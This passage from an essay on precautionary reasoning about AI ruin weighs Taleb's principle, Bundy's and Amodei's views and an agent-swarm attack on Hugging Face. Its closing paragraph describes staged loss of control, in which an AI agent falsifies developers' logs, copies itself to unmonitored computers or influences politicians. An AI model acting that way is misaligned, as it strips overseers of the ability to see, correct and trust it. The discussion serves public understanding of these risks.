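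Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking such a risk will eventually be ruined, but this is true only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If developers started with a risk of one in 10,000 and halved it with each redesign, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000. But it is hard to find out how to halve the risk of something that has never happened.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes another problem. A world without advanced AI might also face ruin, perhaps from a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. Both choices would then risk an infinite loss, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either. We would have to compare the probabilities of ruin after all, even though nobody knows them.

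Much therefore depends on whether an AI failure could be ruinous. Taleb and colleagues would apply their principle only to extreme cases, which they think include genetically modified crops but not nuclear energy. Many scientists disagree about the crops, which shows how disputed the risk of ruin can be. Bundy thought that badly behaved machines would threaten individuals but not humanity, unless someone was stupid enough to put them in charge of weapons of mass destruction. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, and he expects the possible damage to increase from there as AI becomes more powerful. His forecast is a judgement about how quickly capabilities will grow, and the July attack alone can't confirm it.

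People usually intervene and redesign a system after an accident. If an AI failure could be impossible to repair, they would have to do both beforehand, which would mean stopping a system that hasn't yet done serious harm and redesigning it based on tests, theory and smaller failures.

There may well be smaller failures to learn from. *Engineering a Safer World*, whose author used to model these risks at the British government's AI safety institute, suggests that people would probably lose control in stages, with one breach making the next easier. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI agent can interfere with the people and institutions meant to oversee it. It might falsify the logs its developers rely on, copy itself to computers they don't monitor, or influence the politicians who write the rules. Each of these would give people a chance to notice the problem and stop it, but would also make the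 next stage harder to see.
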